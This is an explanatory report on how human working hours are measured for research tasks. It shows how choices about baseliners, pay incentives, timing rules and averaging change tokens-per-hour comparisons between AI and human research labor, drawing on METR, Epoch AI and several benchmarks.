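# Measuring the human time a research task takes for AI cost comparisons

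## Why comparing AI and human research costs requires human hours

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do some of the work of software engineers and machine-learning researchers. People who plan research budgets or forecast how fast AI will improve want to know how the cost of AI research labor compares with the cost of human research labor. AI companies charge for each token, a unit of text of about three quarters of an English word, that a language model reads or writes, while human researchers earn a wage for their time. To compare the two costs, an analyst has to know how long a person would take to do the same task.

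The time a person needs for a research task is harder to measure than an AI's token count, which software logs automatically. Someone has to be timed doing the task, recall how long it took, or estimate it. Much of the available evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and covers mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so it may not apply to other sciences.

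### One task, done by people and by an AI

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, gave people and AI models a handful of real repair jobs from METR's code. One job was to fix a plotting script that crashed with a missing-file error. A staff member who maintains the code fixed it in 5 minutes, while an outside contractor took 81 minutes. Both fixes earned full marks. OpenAI's model o1 averaged 0.875 out of 1 over six attempts at the same job.

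Suppose o1 used 200,000 tokens on the fix at $10 per million tokens, and both people earn $60 an hour. The AI's fix then costs $2, while the maintainer's 5 minutes cost $5 and the contractor's 81 minutes cost $81. The AI therefore costs two fifths as much as the maintainer but about a fortieth as much as the contractor. The token cost and the wage are the same in both comparisons, so the difference comes from how long each person took.

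A price in dollars per repair is no use for a larger or smaller job. Human hours measure how much work a task contains, so an analyst can use the cost of one task to estimate the cost of another.

### The tokens-per-hour factor

The tokens-per-hour factor puts this into one number:

F = T / H

Here T is the number of tokens an AI uses on a task and H is the number of human hours the same task takes. In the example above, F is 2.4 million tokens per human hour if H is the maintainer's 5 minutes, and about 148,000 if H is the contractor's 81 minutes.

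Multiplying the number of tokens an AI uses per hour of human work by the price of a token gives the cost of replacing that hour. In Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, GPT-5, released in August 2025, typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour. At $10 per million tokens, that work cost $1 to $10, while a software engineer might earn $50 to $100 for it. Such a figure holds only for tasks the AI can do, and over many tasks it also depends on how the analyst combines the ratios from each task.

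Dividing by H also guards against the common mistake of reading longer tasks as more expensive AI labor. If the AI's token bill per task rises tenfold in a year, but the newer tasks would also take a person ten times as long, F is unchanged, and at the same token price an hour's worth of work costs the same as before. Nobody can tell from the token bill alone whether AI labor has become more expensive or the tasks have become longer.

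The other use runs from computing power to people. An analyst estimates how many tokens a company's chips can produce in a day, then divides by the tokens needed to match one person's working day. The result is a number of researcher-equivalents: the human researchers whose hourly work that flow of tokens would match. Epoch AI made such a calculation for OpenAI's computing power in 2025, counting workers in general rather than researchers, in these steps:

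- OpenAI had chips equal to about 480,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors for running its models, enough for roughly 10²⁵ arithmetic operations a day.
- GPT-5 probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token, which works out at 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. A separate estimate from ChatGPT's message traffic came to about 20 trillion, and Epoch AI settled on a median of 19 trillion.
- At 100,000 to 1 million tokens per human hour, an eight-hour day takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens.
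- Dividing 19 trillion by those two figures gives 2.4 million to 24 million workers.

The tenfold range in the last line comes entirely from F.

Epoch AI also made an estimate that doesn't require timing people on tasks. People think at around 380 words a minute, which comes to some 240,000 tokens over an eight-hour day, or 30,000 an hour. By that measure, OpenAI could have run the equivalent of about 80 million workers. Epoch AI acknowledged that a token of human thought may not be equivalent to a token from GPT-5. For example, GPT-5 translates text with far fewer tokens than a human translator would need at thinking speed. Timing a person on the same task avoids this problem because it compares the time needed to produce the same work, however many tokens each uses. However, the timed tasks are software tasks, and Epoch AI did not want to rely on them alone either. It combined both methods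 to get a median estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

The cost of AI research includes computing time for experiments as well as tokens. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI models with 24 human experts at designing machine-learning experiments, mainly by measuring how much processor time each needed to reach a given score. That comparison does not require human hours. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, reached the experts' level with 2.3 times less experimental computing (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). But the paper also puts the model's cost at roughly one thirtieth of the experts' average cost per run, and calculating that figure requires pricing the experts' time.

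### Timed, self-reported and estimated hours

A baseliner is a person who attempts a task for comparison with an AI. A human baseline is one recorded attempt, including its duration and outcome. Evaluators then assign the task a single duration, called its time rating, which is usually the value of H in the formula. A time rating can be based on three kinds of hours.

Timed hours are measured with a clock or a screen recording while the person works. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 human baselines totaling 2,529 hours, with at least one baseline for 148 of their 169 tasks.

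Self-reported hours come from the person who did the work, either from memory or from a log. METR (2026) needed them for its study of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers try to train a language model as quickly as possible. METR had to reconstruct the effort that volunteers had put in over about two years. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors, and their answers implied roughly 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed.

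Estimated hours come from a person or AI model that did not do the task. METR also had the model Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind each improvement in the speedrun, and this estimate also came out near 16 hours. At an assumed $150 an hour, a 1% gain costs about $2,500 in human labor. METR stressed that the number is very uncertain. The agreement between the interviews and the model is somewhat reassuring, but neither figure came from timing the work. The contributors also said that they spent most of their time on ideas that failed, and an outsider who looks only at the finished improvements could easily leave that time out.

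METR used the $2,500 to find what it calls an expenditure horizon, the budget at which human labor becomes more cost-effective than an AI agent. For the agents it tested, the estimates ranged from $0 to $3,300. These dollar amounts depend on the 16 hours. If a 1% gain took 32 hours instead, human progress would cost twice as much, and any agent that made real progress would remain more cost-effective than human labor up to a larger budget.

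### The time horizon

METR's best-known use of time ratings is the time horizon. An AI system's 50% time horizon is the time rating at which the system is predicted to succeed half the time. Kwa and colleagues ran each AI agent about eight times on each task, marked every run as a success or a failure, and fitted this curve:

p(success) = σ((log h − log t) · β)

In the formula, t is the task's time rating, h is the agent's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability, and turns zero into one half. When a task's rating equals the agent's horizon, the two logarithms cancel, so the predicted success rate is 50%. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If the gap is fivefold, an agent with a one-hour 50% horizon has a predicted success rate of about 35% on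 a two-hour task and about 12% on a ten-hour task.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour time horizon measures the difficulty of a task in human time, not how long the AI works, and that AI agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. METR does not report exact AI running times because they vary so much with the company that hosts the model and the software around it. This variation is also a good reason to use tokens rather than the AI's running time in the numerator of the fraction in F.

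The time horizon cannot replace H either. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems take a thousand hours of human labor, and a cost comparison should count all of them. For the time horizon, METR treats them as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because the work splits so easily. The horizon is also a fitted value, so it changes when the fit changes. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of the older GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. To calculate F, an analyst should use the human hours for the particular tasks on which the AI used its tokens.

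### Logarithms and geometric means

The horizon formula uses the logarithm of time because task durations vary so widely. The tasks in the 2025 paper take from 1 second to 30 hours, a ratio of more than 100,000. On an ordinary scale, all the tasks under an hour would be crowded into one corner of the chart. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 5 to 10 minutes is as large as the step from 5 to 10 hours. This is appropriate because an extra five minutes doubles the length of a 5-minute task but hardly changes that of a 5-hour task.

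Evidence suggests that human time is also a suitable scale for AI systems. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data on 228 tasks, found that the logarithm of human time tracks how difficult a task is for AI well overall, although the relationship has a noticeable kink between 2 and 30 minutes.

The same reasoning applies when several people do one task. Suppose three baseliners take 1, 4 and 16 hours. The ordinary average is 7 hours, and the slowest person accounts for most of it. The geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 4 × 16, which is 4 hours. The fastest person took a quarter of that time and the slowest took four times as long, so the two balance. Averaging the logarithms of the durations and converting back gives the same result.

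Kwa and colleagues used the geometric mean because it predicted AI performance better than the ordinary average. But an employer who hired all three people would pay for 21 hours, or 7 per completed task, which is the ordinary average. If an AI used 700,000 tokens on the task, its F would be 175,000 with the geometric mean of 4 hours and 100,000 with the ordinary average.

### What fixes the human hours

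The value of H therefore depends on decisions made before any division. The first is which activities to include in the time. A baseliner has to read the instructions, set up the software and abandon some bad ideas, and the evaluator must decide which of these belong to the task. Waiting is particularly difficult to classify in machine-learning research, where the evaluator must decide whether a person who starts a ten-hour training run and goes home to bed is still working on it.

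H also depends on who does the task. METR's contractors are skilled professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience, and H might well be different for a leading specialist or a recent graduate. It also depends on how well the person already knows the project, as the 5-minute and 81-minute repairs show. METR advises readers to think of its two-hour tasks as taking two hours for a new hire or a freelancer, not for someone who already knows the project.

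If several people attempt the task, the evaluator must also combine their times, and must settle what to do with those who gave up.

Finally, it matters whether anyone was timed doing the task. For 21 of the 169 tasks in the 2025 paper, researchers estimated the duration. Longer tasks are more expensive to time, and by May 2026 METR was warning that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. It published an update that November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review report, the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the originals, and the durations of those longer tasks are estimates.

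## How people are timed on research tasks

Most of the human hours behind METR's time horizons come from recordings of people at work. The clock starts when a person receives a task and stops when they submit an answer. Kwa and colleagues used three sets of tasks, which differ in what the person has to achieve and when the clock runs.

HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take people from 1 minute to 30 hours. People work toward a target score, and the result is the time they take to reach it. RE-Bench, which Wijk and colleagues published in 2024, consists of seven machine-learning research tasks. On each task, people have eight hours to score as high as possible. One task is to repair a language model whose embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, have been scrambled.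 SWAA (software atomic actions) consists of 66 single steps that take 1 to 30 seconds, such as choosing which of four files is most likely to contain a password.

The 2,529 recorded hours are spread unevenly across these sets. SWAA accounts for 249 of the 807 attempts but only about two hours of work, because each question takes half a minute at most. The other 558 attempts average about four and a half hours each.

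### From a written task to a recorded attempt

An HCAST task comes with written instructions, starting materials such as code or data, and a program that scores the answer between 0 and 1. The instructions run from a sentence or two to a few paragraphs. In one task, which takes people about 56 minutes, the person receives example files in two data formats, works out the rules for converting one into the other, and writes a script that applies them.

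Before relying on a task, METR had at least one person complete it, which confirmed that the instructions were sufficient. Many of these trial attempts came from METR's own staff or followed looser rules, so Kwa and colleagues left them out of the baselines. Jaffe and Sherburn checked the tasks in TasteVal, their test of experimental design, more extensively. They reviewed each written specification, then examined trial runs by AI agents, and then had a person try to cheat the scoring program before solving the task honestly. They estimate that designing and building a task took 30 hours on average. Faults in a task can distort the recorded times as well as the scores, because an hour lost to a missing file or a broken scoring program is counted as time the person needed for the task.

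METR then matches the task with a professional experienced in the relevant field. The person works on Vivaria, the software platform METR uses to run AI agents, and the agents get the same tools as the people. If the person had a faster computer, or could search the internet when the AI could not, the two would no longer be doing the same task.

METR records the screen and audio of the person being timed, and staff review the recordings by hand for cheating, mainly the use of AI. If the person secretly asks a chatbot for the solution, the recorded time is for a human using AI, so comparing it with an AI's time no longer compares human labor with AI labor.

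Other fields use lighter versions of this procedure. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of computational biology tasks for testing whether AI agents pose a biosecurity risk, had its baseliners state on a form how long each task took. Those hired through the freelancing site Upwork also had to turn on the site's time tracker, which takes screenshots, so the organizers could check the stated times and whether baseliners had followed the ban on AI tools. Baseliners hired in other ways only reported their own times, though they did so right after finishing, while their memory was fresh.

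How people are paid also affects how fast they work. METR gave bonuses for completing a task and for completing it faster than other baseliners. *ABC-Bench* paid on completion and told people that their pay would not depend on the time they reported, which removes a reason to misstate it. However, people paid a fixed sum per task still earn more per hour by finishing sooner. Both arrangements probably produce shorter times than an ordinary salary would, because a salaried researcher gains little by finishing early. If so, the recorded hours are somewhat too low for estimating what an employer pays, and the tokens-per-hour factor is too high.

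After the review, METR discards attempts with problems such as forbidden AI use. It also excludes failed attempts when it calculates how long a task takes, which can change the result considerably. Of roughly 460 attempts at HCAST tasks, 286 remained as successful baselines.

### Working to a target or to a time limit

HCAST measures how long a person takes to reach a set target. The RE-Bench organizers instead chose a period of eight hours and measured how much people achieved in it, so the benchmark's time rating is eight hours. To set a pass mark for AI systems, Kwa and colleagues averaged the scores of people who had worked for between seven and nine hours.

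Fixing the time at eight hours moves the uncertainty from the hours to the pass mark. Suppose the baseliners on one RE-Bench task are unusually good. Their average score is high, so an AI needs more tokens to match it, and the tokens-per-hour factor rises even though H, the number of human hours, is still eight. If the same baseliners had worked to a target score instead, they would have finished early and lowered H. The factor would still have risen, but the change would have been visible in the hours.

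RE-Bench baseliners could also use AI tools, and Kwa and colleagues warn that this may have raised their scores. People probably get more done in eight hours with AI help than without it.

A time limit can also hide how quickly the work was done. Given eight hours, a researcher might reach a good result after three and spend the other five improving it slightly. An AI that matches the final score then gets credit for eight hours of human work, while one that scores just below it gets none. TasteVal partly avoids this problem by recording the score throughout each attempt, which lets Jaffe and Sherburn find when an expert first reached a given score. But they measure this in processor time, and a cost comparison would need it in the expert's working hours.

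TasteVal's hours also cover only part of a research job. The experts designed experiments and interpreted the results, but an AI agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.8 wrote and ran all the code. The models under test worked with the same agent. Dividing a model's own tokens by the experts' hours therefore gives a tokens-per-hour figure for directing research, which shouldn't be applied to a researcher who also spends half the week programming.

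### What people do during the recorded hours

Kwa and colleagues watched 50 recordings to see how people spent their time. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. On a 10-minute task, that leaves 2.5 to 7.5 minutes for the work itself.

Across the recordings, baseliners also spent over 25% of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to set up port forwarding (routing network traffic from one machine to another), even though METR designed the tasks to require little background. These percentages are only a rough guide, because the fifty recordings cover less than a tenth of the longer attempts and Kwa and colleagues call the survey small.

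Reading the instructions takes about the same time whether the task is easy or hard, so including it distorts the measured times of short tasks much more than those of long ones. Suppose instructions and submission take five minutes on every task. A task rated at 10 minutes then contains 5 minutes of real work, and one rated at eight hours contains 7 hours and 55 minutes. The long task is 48 times as large as the short one by rated time, but 95 times as large by real work.

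There is a good case for including reading time in a cost comparison, because an AI also has to read the instructions and the tokens it uses are part of its bill. Excluding reading from the human hours but not from the token count would make the AI look more expensive than it is. The case for counting time spent learning how to submit an answer is weaker, because that work comes from the test and an employee would rarely have to do it. There is a better case for counting time spent relearning a tool, which is a normal part of a programmer's day that the employer pays for.

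The measured time also includes time spent on ideas that fail, as it should, since research consists largely of following wrong leads. In TasteVal, experts proposed about 49 experiments in each of the best attempts, although a single submission determined the final score. They canceled about five of these experiments partway through. An automated check rejected another five or six before they ran, usually because the description left out information the coding agent needed. These rejections were 69% less frequent in the last 10 hours of processor time than in the first 10, which suggests that the experts spent some of their early hours learning how to write for the coding agent.

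### When the clock starts and stops

SWAA tasks are too short to time with METR's usual setup, which adds seconds or tens of seconds to each attempt. An extra 20 seconds on a two-second question would make the recorded time eleven times the true time. METR therefore had its own employees answer the questions in a custom web app. The app's timer starts after the person has read the general instructions and stops when they choose a response, so it covers only reading and answering the question.

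On multiple-choice questions, people had only one try, which discouraged guessing. On questions where they had to fill in a word or number, they could keep trying until they got it right or gave up, so their recorded time includes time spent on wrong answers. METR collected four attempts at each multiple-choice question and three at each of the others.

The times for a 30-second SWAA task and a 1-minute HCAST task are not directly comparable, because the 30 seconds are nearly all work, while a good part of the minute may be spent on instructions and submission. Calculating tokens per hour across both sets therefore mixes two definitions of an hour. This matters little for research costs, since researchers are rarely hired for tasks as short as half a minute, and the simplest solution is to leave the SWAA tasks out.

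The end of a task can be just as unclear. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a benchmark of office work such as preparing documents, has an expert assess each finished piece. If it isn't good enough, the worker revises it, and the revision time is added to the total. METR would count the same first submission as a failure and leave its time out of the task's duration. The office procedure is closer to what an employer pays for, since employees usually have to fix inadequate work. But it needs an expert to judge every submission, whereas HCAST scores submissions automatically.

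*OmegaUse-OfficeVal* also has a useful safeguard. A third person does the task when the slower of two accepted times is more than 1.3 times the faster one, as with times of 60 and 80 minutes. Office tasks are more uniform than research tasks, so this rule would probably require a third person on a great many research tasks.

None of these measurements includes the time someone else spends checking the work. Kwa and colleagues measured this separately for the repair jobs from METR's own code. The staff who maintain the code took an average of 3.5 minutes to review each solution, and contractors took 8 minutes. These are long reviews for a repair that a maintainer could have done in five minutes. Human work needs checking too, but if an AI needs three attempts to produce one acceptable repair, someone may have to review all three. Kwa and colleagues therefore include the reviewer's time in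 the costs that determine whether an AI is worth using.

### Active time and elapsed time

Elapsed time is all the time from the start of a task to its end. Active time leaves out the periods when the person isn't working, which on longer tasks include eating, sleeping and waiting for computers.

Suppose a researcher starts at nine in the morning, takes an hour for lunch, spends two hours idle while a model trains, and finishes at seven in the evening. The elapsed time is ten hours, or nine without lunch, or seven without lunch and the idle wait. A screen recording helps to separate these, but imperfectly, because a researcher who plans the next experiment on a walk will look idle.

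Machine-learning research involves a lot of waiting. In one RE-Bench task, a person has eight hours to predict the best settings for a large training run by experimenting only with runs at least 50 times smaller. The share of that time they spend working depends on whether they have something useful to do while the small runs finish.

TasteVal shows how much different measures of time can differ. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of processor time and last up to 120 hours in total. Jaffe and Sherburn counted processor time only while the processor was busy, so an expert could think for an afternoon without using any of it. The median expert worked for 67 hours. The median AI attempt lasted 48 hours, most of which must have been spent running experiments, since nearly all attempts ended when the 40 processor hours ran out. A model that thought faster could have saved only a few of those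 hours.

The time experts spent waiting for experiments was at least partly work. While an experiment ran, they could follow its progress, cancel it, plan the next one or read papers. They could also ask another AI model about the coding agent's progress, and they asked a median of 28 questions per attempt.

Whether to include idle waiting depends on what else the researcher could be doing. Active hours give the fairer cost if the researcher can work on another project during a two-hour training run, but if they have to stay available, the employer pays for those two hours. In TasteVal, a model could put itself to sleep until an experiment finished, and it used no tokens while asleep. Counting human waiting time therefore adds to H without adding to T, the number of tokens, and makes the AI look cheaper per human hour. This is misleading unless the employer would have paid someone to wait.

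### Preparation before the task

People also do work before timing starts. Jaffe and Sherburn paid each expert to spend 4 to 16 hours studying the research relevant to the task and writing a short review of it. At this stage, the experts saw only a brief summary of the problem. Jaffe and Sherburn did this to make the human side of the comparison as strong as possible.

Whether the experts' hours include reading papers doesn't affect TasteVal's main measure, because reading uses no processor time. It does affect the number of tokens per human hour. The models could search the web and read papers during their attempts, and their token totals include this research. Counting those tokens but leaving out the experts' reading would overstate the tokens used per human hour. If the median of 67 hours excludes the reading, adding it would bring the total to between 71 and 83 hours, an increase of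 6% to 24%.

The effect is much larger on a shorter task. In a hypothetical example, a person's recording lasts eight hours, including two hours relearning tools (a quarter of the time, as in METR's recordings) and one hour waiting idly for a training run. An AI completes the same task with 4 million tokens. The table shows the human hours and the tokens-per-hour factor under different rules for which hours count.

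| What counts as time on the task | Human hours | Tokens per human hour |
|---|---|---|
| Recording without relearning or idle waiting | 5 | 800,000 |
| Recording without idle waiting | 7 | 571,000 |
| Whole recording | 8 | 500,000 |
| Whole recording plus a 4-hour literature review | 12 | 333,000 |
| Whole recording plus a 16-hour literature review | 24 | 167,000 |

The person and the AI do the same work in every row, but the factor varies almost fivefold depending on the rule. At $10 per million tokens, replacing an hour of human work costs $8 under the first rule and $1.67 under the last.

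The bottom row overstates the human time per task, which favors the AI, if the reading is useful for more than one task. A researcher who reads for 16 hours and then completes four tasks in the same field has spent 4 hours of preparation on each, which gives 12 hours per task. If the employer has a specialist who knows the literature, the extra preparation may be close to zero. The length of the whole recording is a sensible default for most purposes, with preparation time added when the AI's token count includes equivalent reading.

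### What timed hours cost

Timing people is expensive, which limits how many long tasks have measured hours. David Rein, the METR researcher who led the work on HCAST, recalled in a September 2025 interview (AXRP, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*) that its baselines cost at least tens of thousands of dollars and possibly the low hundreds of thousands, though he was unsure of the figure. His estimate is plausible, since METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, according to *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). At that rate, the 2,529 hours in the 2025 paper, which include RE-Bench, would cost about $126,000 before bonuses.

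Specialists cost more. Jaffe and Sherburn valued their experts' time at $119 an hour and estimated that a human attempt cost $9,123 on average, including computing and the coding agent. The 24 attempts cost about $219,000 in total, or about $27,000 for each of the eight tasks.

The cost of timing people rises faster than the length of the task. AXRP's interview gives three reasons: longer tasks call for more specialized people, those people charge more, and they fail more often. If an evaluator wants three successful attempts at each of 20 40-hour tasks, and half of all attempts fail after using the full time, the evaluator needs 120 attempts and 4,800 hours, nearly twice the total for the 2025 paper. Those hours would cost $240,000 at METR's minimum rate and about $571,000 at the rate for TasteVal's experts.

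Recruiting people for very long tasks may be harder than paying them. A single attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 at METR's rate, but Lee doubts that METR could find many experienced programmers to attempt one, since a lot of them would have to leave their jobs for a month. In 2025, METR paid people for up to eight hours per task.

Demand for long tasks is still growing. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, it increased the number rated at eight hours or more from 14 to 31. By the time of METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), AI agents could complete nearly all the tasks in the larger set, and METR concluded that it needed even longer ones. Because there are so few long tasks, each one strongly affects the estimates. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimated time horizon of Anthropic's Claude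 Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20 hours.

Cost also affects what kind of work gets timed. Very few of METR's tasks have severe consequences for a single mistake, and Kwa and colleagues say this was partly to keep baselining affordable. If one slip could ruin a day's attempt, METR would have to pay for many more days to get one success. Real research includes mistakes this serious, such as a dataset error discovered only after a long training run. The available timings are therefore little help in estimating how long people take when they have to work that carefully.

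Rein said that creating the tasks was even harder and more expensive than timing people on them. One way to save on both is to use work that people have already done, but nobody timed that work, so the hours have to come from memory or estimates.

### What studies should report

Results depend heavily on how a study timed its participants, so readers need to know the details. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, sets two levels of disclosure for human baselines. At a minimum, a report must state how much time participants had and what resources they could use, such as the internet. For full credit, it must also describe how the organizers motivated participants and how much time participants actually spent on a typical question.

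The standard's reason for this is that people who are rushed, poorly equipped or unmotivated will score worse than they could, just as a badly set-up AI model will. For cost comparisons, the minimum should include the time people actually spent. *ABC-Bench* gave its baseliners a five-hour limit per task. Suppose people typically finish one of its tasks in two hours and an AI uses 1 million tokens on it. An analyst who knows only the five-hour limit would calculate 200,000 tokens per human hour, when the correct figure is 500,000.

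A published duration is most useful for AI cost comparisons when the study also states what the person did before timing started, whether the clock ran during breaks and training runs, and whether the time includes revisions. Each detail takes one sentence to report, and without them a reader can't tell which row of the table above a reported time of eight hours belongs in.

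## Whose hours are measured: specialists, contractors and staff

Studies that time people on research tasks usually call those people experts, but the word covers three qualities. General skill is how well and how fast a person works on most tasks in a field. Specialty knowledge is experience with the exact kind of work a task requires. Motivation is how hard the person tries to finish, and to finish soon. Each quality lowers H, the human hours for the task, and a person can have one without the others.

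Kwa and colleagues describe an eight-hour HCAST task in which people speed up a program that tests stock trades on past data. The goal is to make it 30 times faster by writing CUDA kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics processors. An excellent programmer who has never written a CUDA kernel will spend part of the eight hours learning how, so a less talented programmer who writes them every week may finish sooner. Either may abandon the task after an hour if another task pays better.

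A cost comparison can account for skill and specialty knowledge through wages, because employers pay more for both. Motivation is harder to account for because it depends on the terms of the test, which differ from those of an ordinary job.

### The people behind the timings

Witkin writes in *Against the METR graph*, a critique of METR's methods, that METR found most of its HCAST contractors through its employees' professional contacts. The contractors typically had more than three years of experience or a degree from one of the world's top 100 universities. 140 engineers made 563 attempts at tasks in the full HCAST collection, about four each.

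Kwa and colleagues report that most of the people they timed attended a top-100 university. The group averaged about five years' experience, but the software engineers had more than the specialists in machine learning and cybersecurity. If experience makes people faster, the recorded times for machine-learning tasks, which are the closest to AI research, are somewhat longer than those for software tasks of the same difficulty.

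The shortest time ratings come from METR's own employees, who answered the SWAA questions, and the other ratings come from different people. METR dropped five of the original 71 SWAA questions because more than one person failed them. The employees succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at the remaining questions.

The contractors who attempted the RE-Bench tasks came from the same pool as those for HCAST and had the same incentives. The average score that sets each pass mark gives equal weight to a specialist in the task's exact topic and a capable generalist.

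For TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn chose 24 experts whose research experience related directly to their task and who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Nvidia and the University of Oxford. The experts were not allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and only the best attempt became the standard for the AI models.

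### How far people differ on the same task

The between-person spread is the factor by which completion times differ among people doing the same task. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates it from tasks that several baseliners completed. The analysis treats each recorded time as the task's true length multiplied by a random factor, whose logarithm follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.78. About 80% of attempts then take between a third of the true length and three times the true length, which for a four-hour task is between 1 hour 20 minutes and 12 hours.

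Two people can differ by more than that, because one may be fast and the other slow. Under the same model, half of all pairs differ by a factor of more than 2.1, and one pair in ten by a factor of more than six. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* calls in a third person when two times differ by a factor of more than 1.3, which would happen with about four pairs in five on METR's tasks. A maintainer and a contractor took 5 and 81 minutes on the same repair. A gap that wide would occur in only about one pair in ninety, so knowledge of the code probably explains most of it.

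The figure of 0.78 covers only people who finished. It leaves out those who gave up because they would have needed too long, so the spread among all qualified people is probably wider. The figure also mixes lasting differences in ability with luck on the day, such as whether someone's first idea worked.

With a spread this wide, the choice of attempt has a large effect. If an evaluator timed three people and kept only the fastest, H would typically be about half the task's true length. TasteVal kept the best attempt by score rather than by time, but this also raises the human standard. Jaffe and Sherburn saw large differences in performance among their experts.

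That choice also affects TasteVal's cost comparison. The best AI model costs $282 per attempt, one thirtieth of the average cost of an expert's attempt, but the score to beat is the best expert score on each task. An employer who couldn't tell in advance which expert would do best would have to pay all of them, an average of three per task, and the AI's cost would then be closer to one hundredth of the human cost.

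In a January 2026 note by one of the time-horizon paper's main authors, METR acknowledged that different conventions for measuring human time could change time horizons by a factor of more than 1.25. One such convention is the skill of the baseliners. The note says top engineers, such as employees of AI laboratories, would be faster than METR's contractors, but it doesn't estimate by how much.

Skill alone could change H by a factor well above 1.25, which is equivalent to a cut of one fifth. METR estimates that using the ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would by itself raise the averages by about 25%. In METR's model, the fastest tenth of attempts take less than 37% of the true length. Some of that speed is luck, so a pool made up entirely of very fast people wouldn't cut H by that much, but it could easily cut it by more than a fifth.

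### How pay changes what people do

METR asks its contractors to work as quickly as possible and offers large bonuses for completion and speed. According to Witkin, HCAST contractors earned a base rate of $50 to $100 an hour. Those who completed a task also received a bonus of half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time baseliners spent on it. The fastest contractor to complete the task received another bonus of their full hourly rate multiplied by that average time.

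Suppose three people, each on $80 an hour, complete a task in 2, 4 and 6 hours, so the average is 4 hours.

| Time taken | Hourly pay | Completion bonus | Speed bonus | Total | Total per hour worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | $160 | $160 | $320 | $640 | $320 |
| 4 hours | $320 | $160 | $0 | $480 | $120 |
| 6 hours | $480 | $160 | $0 | $640 | $107 |

Witkin objects to timing people who are paid by the hour, because they earn more by taking longer. The table partly supports this. The slowest person earns as much from the task as the fastest, and someone who doesn't expect to win the speed bonus gains another $80 for every extra hour. But the fastest person has four hours left for other work, and if METR has more tasks to offer, working slowly means giving up the chance of another bonus. So hourly pay probably lengthens recorded times mainly for people who have no other task waiting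 and little hope of being fastest. Staff also review the screen recordings, which makes obvious idling risky.

The same terms encourage people to abandon hard tasks. Leaving aside the speed bonus, a contractor on $80 an hour who takes the average time for a task can expect to earn $88 an hour if the chance of success is 20%. On an easier task with an 80% chance, the expected pay is $112 an hour. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that their payments encouraged contractors to guess quickly or give up early and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. In the recordings, they saw people give up on tasks that seemed within their ability.

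Pay incentives appear to have a large effect on how often baseliners fail. Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon for the baseliners in the same way as for AI models. They expected about eight hours, because METR paid people for up to eight hours per task, but the result was about 1.5 hours. They consider this artificially low because many of the failures seemed to result from the incentives. A salaried researcher usually can't drop a difficult problem for an easier one that pays better, so the contractors' failure rate is a poor guide to how often an employee would fail. The failures also affect the time ratings, because METR calculates them from successful attempts alone.

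### Witkin's objection to the sample

Witkin's broader objection is that METR's sample is too small and too closely connected to METR to show how long software engineers in general take. He says it has around three people per task, all recruited through the same social network. He gets three by dividing 286 successful attempts by 97 HCAST tasks. METR had to estimate the duration of 21 of those tasks, so the timed ones averaged somewhat more than three successful attempts each, though Witkin is probably right that the hardest had fewer. Because each contractor made about four attempts, one unusually fast person can also lower the ratings of several tasks.

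METR's January note addresses the concern about sample size without mentioning Witkin. METR concedes that each timed task has few baselines and explains that it did as little timing as it could while still getting a robust result, because timing was so expensive. When METR added random noise to the human times, its results hardly changed. Kwa and colleagues also repeated their analysis with only the baseliners they trusted most, with only the fastest time on each task, and with only the slowest. Their results were largely unaffected each time.

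This handles random differences between people well. With three successful attempts and a spread of 0.78, the geometric mean falls within a factor of about 1.8 of the true length 80% of the time. That error is large for one task, but high and low errors mostly cancel out over dozens of tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, also allows for error in the human times.

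Recruiting from one network also biases all the ratings in the same direction, and adding tasks doesn't remove that bias. If METR's contacts work 1.5 times as fast as typical engineers, every rating is a third shorter than the time a typical engineer would need, whether METR times 100 tasks or 1,000.

Witkin's objection has little effect on METR's trend, because METR is mainly concerned with how fast time horizons grow, and multiplying every rating by the same number leaves the growth rate unchanged. The objection matters a great deal for cost comparisons, because that multiplication does change the tokens-per-hour factor, F. In the same example, F would be 1.5 times too high for anyone who wants to know the cost of replacing a typical engineer.

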